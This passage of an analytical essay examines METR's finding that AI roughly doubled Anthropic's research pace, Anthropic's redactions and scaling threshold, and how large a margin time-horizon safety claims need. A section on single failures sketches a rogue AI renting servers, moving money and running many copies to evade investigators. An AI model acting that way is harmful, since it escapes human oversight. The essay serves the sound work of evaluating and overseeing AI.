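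After METR's report, the philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument about the newer data. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A straight line fitted to data that includes the jump will be too steep. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in the year from October 2025. If about five of those points came from the jump, the underlying pace would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. This is roughly the speed-up Ord finds in Anthropic's scores after allowing for Mythos.

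Ord's figure lies inside METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3, so he and METR disagree more about what to expect next than about the past. A company can repeat a jump from a bigger training run only by paying for another increase in scale. But if AI assistance caused the faster pace, each better model helps build the next, and the acceleration could continue or grow without any special increase in spending.

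The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR said the redacted evidence had made it take the twofold finding more seriously. This is a fair answer to the charge that METR relied too heavily on one line on a chart, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence. On the public evidence alone, Ord's reading remains a serious possibility.

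### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of what might stop the acceleration. METR could still disclose what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had redacted the report, and which findings depended on the redacted material.

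Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He also said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, many of which matched his own.

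McCandlish's argument about other companies is plausible, because a detailed account of which uses of AI save the most research time would be valuable to any competitor. But the same details would show whether METR was right to credit AI with 80% of the acceleration, and without them nobody outside can judge whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the data.

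People usually worry that a developer with control over a report will suppress alarming findings. This one was published, which is some evidence that Anthropic did not use redactions to soften the conclusion. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the news that its AI was doubling the pace of the company's research. Publication is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the finding were simply embarrassing.

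### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had committed to a threshold of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development.

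In August, Anthropic said it had not reached that point and invited METR to examine the claim. Anthropic had put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2" in its latest public report. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. A reader would be unlikely to guess from Anthropic's wording that the figure was so close to 2. METR's uncertainty is wide enough that there is no practical difference between 1.97 and 2.

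Ajeya Cotra works at METR and described the investigation as her colleagues' work. Based on their report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The measured pace supports her reading, but the answer is less clear if only the acceleration due to AI counts. METR's central estimates are that research moves at twice the old pace and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Adding AI's contribution to the old pace instead gives 1.8. Both figures are slightly below 2, but the upper part of METR's range would put AI's contribution above 2.

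Rodriguez reports that Anthropic soon said in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do about them.

That reversal came less than two months after the Opus 5.5 system card. METR's September evaluation could not have given much warning of it, because the change in the estimate came largely from internal models and records rather than from anything a tester could learn about Opus 5.5 in ten days.

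### What this does to the 2025 arguments

Anthropic's doubling is consistent with METR's 2025 argument that a tenfold speed-up would require nearly full automation. People's remaining work can take up to half the original time in a twofold speed-up, but only up to a tenth in a tenfold one. Assistants that need frequent correction could therefore double the pace without coming close to a tenfold increase.

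But the finding does show that a test of unaided work gives little evidence about acceleration below the tenfold level. A longer horizon probably makes an agent a better assistant, since researchers can hand over larger pieces of work. The benefit also depends on how quickly they notice mistakes, how easily they can try again and whether they choose good problems. When an agent fails at a long task, METR's suite would record only a failure, even though the agent may have done most of the work and a researcher could finish the rest.

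In July 2026, METR concluded that agents working alone had no dramatic effect on progress in the NanoGPT contest, though it left open whether they could dramatically help people. In November, it found that a company had roughly doubled its pace, probably because AI was helping its people. The two studies do not conflict, because they involved different models and the first covered one small contest rather than a whole company. But someone who had used the July result to argue that AI was barely accelerating research would probably have been wrong.

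The later capability tests also suggest that models can assist research without being able to do it independently. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results for public models, in a paper whose title says the models' research abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's staff had found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, but an agent that cannot design a useful evaluation can still build and run one that a researcher has designed. Weak judgement is therefore evidence against full automation, but not against a further speed-up with people in charge. Because these tests covered public models, they cannot show whether Anthropic's stronger internal models had the same weakness.

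The acceleration also matters for forecasts that assume progress will stay on trend. METR published its six-month forecast for OpenAI in November 2025, about a month after Anthropic's pace seems to have changed. A similar forecast for Anthropic, based on its past growth, would have used a rate that was already out of date. METR calls acceleration in capabilities an inherently lagging measure, because it becomes visible only once a model has the new abilities. Establishing Anthropic's change with any confidence took a year, several unreleased models and access to internal data.

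The size of the change surprised experts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and later said he had been seriously wrong. In 2025, METR had relied partly on expert judgement to decide that automated research was still far away. These errors are a reason to give expert judgement less weight, at least on how quickly AI will start to speed up its own development.

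Progress at twice the old rate is still well short of ten times that rate, which would take more than two further doublings. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the following 12 months. But it was not confident in that assessment, which had changed several times during the study as METR received more detailed information.

Some outsiders tried to work out when Claude would go from assisting with research to automating it. Anthropic's figures showed Claude doing almost none of the company's research work end to end in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and predicted that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. thezvi quotes the prediction approvingly, but the series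 of measurements behind it is very short, and the work that AI has not yet taken over may be the hardest to automate. If Todd is even roughly right, though, Anthropic could go from a doubled pace to nearly full automation in little more than a year.

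## How large a margin a safety claim needs

In November 2025, METR judged that a 50% horizon of 20 hours would still be too low for a model to cause a catastrophe by either of the two routes it considered. It did not say what horizon would be high enough, so we can't calculate how far GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was from being dangerous, only how far it was from 20 hours.

### The room up to 20 hours

Horizons grow by doubling, so the room is easiest to count in doublings. A horizon of h hours that doubles every D months reaches 20 hours after

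D × log₂(20/h) months

The table applies this to METR's central estimate, the top of its interval, and the top of the more generous interval that METR got by removing seven faulty tasks and counting cheating as success.

| Starting 50% horizon | Doublings to 20 hours | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 h | 2.9 | 20 months | just under 12 months | 8 months |
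| 5.8 h | 1.8 | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 17.4 h | 0.2 | 6 weeks | 3½ weeks | 2½ weeks |

The 89-day rate is METR's later estimate for models since 2024 on the TH1.1 suite. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer horizon on that suite, so the last column is slightly too generous.

METR allowed for OpenAI having had a similar model 60 days before the release, which takes about two months off every entry in the table and leaves no time in the bottom row. If the task horizon starts at the top of METR's main interval and doubles every four months, only five months remain, less than the six that METR's claim covered.

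The same formula gives the effect of an error on the margin. If METR underestimated the horizon by a factor of two, the margin shrinks by one doubling time, which is seven months or four. A better agent program that lengthened the horizon by half would shrink it by about four months or a little over two. If harm becomes possible only at 40 hours, the margin grows by one doubling time. METR believed that it had some extra margin of this kind, but without a figure for the danger level, nobody can say whether it would cover a given error.

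### Choosing a success rate

Measuring horizons at 50% makes statistical sense because the estimate is less sensitive to errors in the success rate there than at high success rates. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's fitted curve, an error of five percentage points in the success rate moves the 50% horizon by about 28%, while going from 98% to 99% changes the horizon by a factor of 2.4. But this reason is unrelated to danger, and an agent that usually fails at a harmful job could still be dangerous if someone can run it many times.

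The fitted curve gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about a 16% chance on a 20-hour task. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^10 ≈ 0.83

We could therefore ask for a horizon at a lower success rate. On the same curve, the 20% horizon is 14.6 hours and the 10% horizon is about 39 hours. If a 20% chance of completing a 20-hour job were enough for harm, the margin in November 2025 would have been less than half a doubling, or about three months at the slower rate. METR thought the real dangers were much harder than a 20-hour job, so the model was probably not that close. Still, most of the apparent margin came from using a 50% success rate.

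METR's direct test at this length leaves the question largely open. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all ten attempts at two software projects of more than 20 hours. If the attempts were independent and had the same success rate p, the chance of ten failures would be (1 − p)^10, which is still 5% when p is 26%. The failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

Even that is optimistic, because METR made six of the ten attempts with an earlier version of the model. The final version's four failures rule out only success rates above about 53%. To show the same way that the success rate is below 1%, METR would need about 300 independent attempts, all of them failures.

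### Ten attempts at the same job

Independence is a poor assumption for repeated attempts at one task. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of runs in which one AI attempted the same task several times. If the runs had been independent, with success rates given by the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83% (unrelated to the 0.83 above).

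*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a way to estimate how this affects retries. In its model, the chance that r runs of a task all succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task r^(1/k) times as long, where k is estimated from how often pairs of runs agree. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the original suite, Zhao estimates 1/k at 0.24, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.57.

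The chance that two runs both succeed is then about the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a task 18% longer. With Zhao's fitted curve, the model has a 17% chance of completing a 20-hour task in one attempt and a 15% chance of completing it in both of two attempts. So if it succeeds on the first attempt, it has a nearly 90% chance of succeeding on the second. If the attempts were independent, both would succeed only 3% of the time.

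By the same calculation, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is about 22%, instead of 83%. Zhao's interval for 1/k gives a range of roughly 17 to 29%. The calculation depends on assumptions that Zhao says cannot be verified with METR's data, and on very few tasks near 20 hours. But it suggests that simply rerunning an agent on a job it has failed does little to raise the chance of success.

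Retries help much more when something changes between them. Someone who can choose among ten different jobs is closer to the 83% case, because the agent may be able to do one of them. A researcher can also read a failed attempt, correct the instructions and start again from the useful part.

An agent's unreliability is also less reassuring because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring four successes in four attempts shortens an agent's 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its curve would imply a factor of more than seven. A low average success rate therefore partly reflects a mix of tasks the agent can hardly ever do and tasks it can do dependably. An agent that could avoid the tasks it can hardly ever do would be more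 reliable than its average suggests.

Tests on other benchmarks qualify both points. Researchers at Princeton found that every model they tested solved substantially more tasks at least once than it solved every time. Retries would help more on such tasks. The researchers also found that agents had hardly improved at telling which tasks they would solve, so agents may not be good at avoiding the ones they can't.

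### When a single failure matters

In AI R&D automation, a failed attempt usually wastes only money and time, but a rogue AI system that fails might not get another attempt. Suppose it has to complete 50 operations, such as renting servers or moving money, and any failure exposes it. If the operations are independent, it needs a 98.6% success rate on each to have an even chance of completing all 50. At 80% each, its chance would be about one in 70,000.

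Most real failures would fall somewhere in between. A server provider might reject an application and forget about it, while a suspicious payment might lead investigators to the whole operation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates how severe an agent's errors are from how often it succeeds, because two agents with the same average can fail in very different ways. METR's suite gives harmless and disastrous failures the same score of zero.

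Running many copies could also restore the advantage of retrying. If each of 100 copies had an independent 1% chance of establishing itself, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. But copies of one model share weaknesses, and investigators who catch one will learn how to find the others. We cannot determine from the 50% horizon which effect would be stronger.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports an intermediate case in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which describes two simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one attack in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten.

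A success rate of three in ten would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. However, these networks had no active defenders, so a failed attempt had no consequences. On a network where the first failure raised the alarm, the same agent would have at most a 30% chance of success, and probably less. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, which should show how often agents still succeed when failed attempts have consequences.

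### Why the curve does not give a 99% horizon

If a danger requires near-perfect reliability, a 99% horizon would be the natural measure, but METR's suite is far too small to measure one. Kwa's estimate of about 300 tasks in each band of task length follows from the same reasoning as the 300 failures above. Even after 300 straight successes, we could conclude only that the success rate is probably above 99%.

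Even with that many tasks, a few broken ones would spoil the result. Kwa points out in his note for METR that if 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero. The tasks also need to be diverse, because an agent could pass 300 similar programming exercises and still fail when a supplier asked it for identification.

The shape of the curve matters too. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant *hazard*, meaning the same risk of failure in each further minute of work. Success then halves with every additional 50% horizon, like radioactive decay. This changes both ends of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's curve:

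| | METR's logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 2 h 42 min | 2 h 42 min |
| 80% horizon | 30 min | 52 min |
| 99% horizon | 36 seconds | 2 min 21 s |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 16% | 0.6% |

For this model, the logistic curve fits the measured 80% horizon by construction, so the single constant hazard is probably too simple. Ord himself concluded in 2026 that the hazard falls as a task goes on. A falling hazard would be worrying for a long dangerous project, because an agent that got through the early stages would become more and more likely to finish.

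Zhao shows that the time-horizon curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose an agent has a steady 50% risk of failure per hour on half of all tasks, and a steady 5% risk on the others. If we pool the tasks, about 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 8% of the remaining attempts fail in the fifth. The risk is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because nearly all the attempts that survive to the fifth hour are on the easier tasks.

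Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the curve fits a risk that rises, falls or stays constant during a task. Under Zhao's assumptions, however, repeated runs of the five strongest models on the original suite count against a constant or falling risk. On TH1.1, that result disappears if Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed with people.

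A rising risk would support an inability argument, because it would mean an agent's mistakes compound on long projects. But Zhao's result could also mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would need to test the same task at several lengths, for example by scoring an agent on its first hour, its first four hours and the whole job.

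### What critics ask for

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that no margin of this kind is secure. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities in one cybersecurity benchmark. With a new agent program, it exploited 71%, and all of them when it could try several times.

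If an improvement from 5% to 71% applied to every task on a curve as steep as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold, more than any margin discussed so far would cover. But that improvement started from a very weak setup. METR starts with an agent program it has already tuned, and the two alternatives it tried on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to do worse. A hidden hundredfold gain is therefore unlikely, though METR's checks can't rule out a gain of 50%.

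Barnett and Thiergart are right that a test can't prove an upper limit, but a safety claim doesn't need proof if only an implausibly large error would make it false. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could already have had a 20-hour horizon only if METR had underestimated it more than sevenfold. This argument gets weaker as measured horizons increase, and it also has to cover what the developer might build next.

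Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what they want from developers who rely on such tests:

- Regulators or developers fix capability thresholds beforehand and decide what happens when a model reaches them.
- The developer publishes every assumption behind the claim, including those about elicitation, and outside experts review the justifications.
- Evaluators test often enough to catch warning signs before the dangerous ability appears.
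- Development stops if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions.

METR's November 2025 report partly meets the second demand. It lists its key assumptions next to OpenAI's statements about them, and has a long section on how METR could be wrong. But METR accepted OpenAI's statements without verifying them, so it stated the assumptions more than it justified them.

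METR did not meet the first demand, because it took its 20-hour bound from the projection and then judged that level safe. An evaluator using that procedure could accept 40 hours the next time, when the projection is higher. A published danger level would make such a change visible, even if the evaluator had good reasons for it.

The demand to stop development is much harder to reconcile with METR's approach. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could currently justify assuming that testers have brought out all of a model's ability to act autonomously. By their standard, then, development could not continue, however short a model's horizon was. METR responds to the same uncertainty with a wider margin and further checks, which is clearly more sensible when the horizon is only a few minutes. The two positions have similar implications once a model's interval reaches the danger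 level, because the test no longer supports a claim of safety.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a standard between these positions. The evidence a regulator requires would depend on how severe and reversible an error would be, and on what alternatives exist. Under this standard, action can also be justified before anyone has settled on a single explanation. A regulator could therefore require stronger security for a model whose horizon is estimated at either 11 or 270 hours before learning which estimate is right.

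METR has promised to base its forecasts on inputs, which partly addresses the criticism from Barnett and Thiergart, who want evaluators to track everything that makes models more capable. They also pointed out that capability forecasts had no track record, though METR now has one successful forecast, for one company.

### Adding up the margin

A safety margin has to cover several things at once. The table shows the size of each for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in doublings of the task horizon, assuming that better elicitation could lengthen the horizon by 50%.

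| What the margin must cover | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of progress, plus 60 days of earlier internal use | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Measurement error, up to the top of METR's main interval | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Better elicitation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Total needed** | **2.8** | **3.7** |
| **Room between 2.7 and 20 hours** | **2.9** | **2.9** |

The claim barely holds if horizons double every seven months and fails if they double every four. At the faster rate, the total would stay under 20 hours only if the model's measured horizon were no more than about an hour and a half, roughly that of o3 in April 2025.

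Adding up the errors this way is strict, because they are unlikely to all be large at once. METR's bootstrap combined the first two rows less strictly and left room for a 50% gain from elicitation, but hardly any more. The strict sum is still useful for deciding when to test again. With a four-month doubling time, for instance, an evaluator could decide beforehand to make no six-month claim once the top of a model's interval passes five hours, because eight months of growth would raise five hours to 20. The top of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's interval, at 5 hours 50 minutes, would already be over that limit.

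A fixed danger level would also settle how much margin there is beyond 20 hours. If METR had been willing to defend a danger level of 40 hours, the claim would have passed even in the right-hand column. But METR would then have had to explain why an agent with a 50% chance of completing a week's work could not dramatically accelerate research, which is much harder to argue than the case for 20 hours.

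### How fast a buffer can shrink

The doubling time may be the least certain number in these calculations. In November 2025, AISI estimated that 80% horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* published the same figure. By February 2026, AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024.

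In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If a safety policy had set a limit of four hours, the horizon would have had to double 3.9 times to reach it. That would have taken about 31 months at AISI's first estimate of the doubling time and about 18 months at its revised estimate, so the revision alone would have shortened the buffer by more than a year.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change. The 4.7-month estimate depended little on any single earlier model, since leaving out one at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this stability did not show that later models would follow the same trend.

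Other estimates also show fast growth, but at different rates. From METR's software results, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for 80% horizons since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus put the doubling time for offensive cybersecurity at 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. A buffer of three doublings would last about 12 months at the fastest of these rates and 29 months at the slowest.

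AISI's measured horizons also understate what the models can do. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. When it removes the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. In the network attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more. AISI presents its figures as a way to follow the trend, and says they do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. A safety claim that used the limited score as an upper bound would rely on a margin that doesn't exist.

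Testing only at each release can miss part of the growth as well. After AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview, it received a newer one, and only the newer version completed both network attacks. An evaluator who had set the threshold at completing both attacks would have found the first version below it and the second above it, although both had the same model name.
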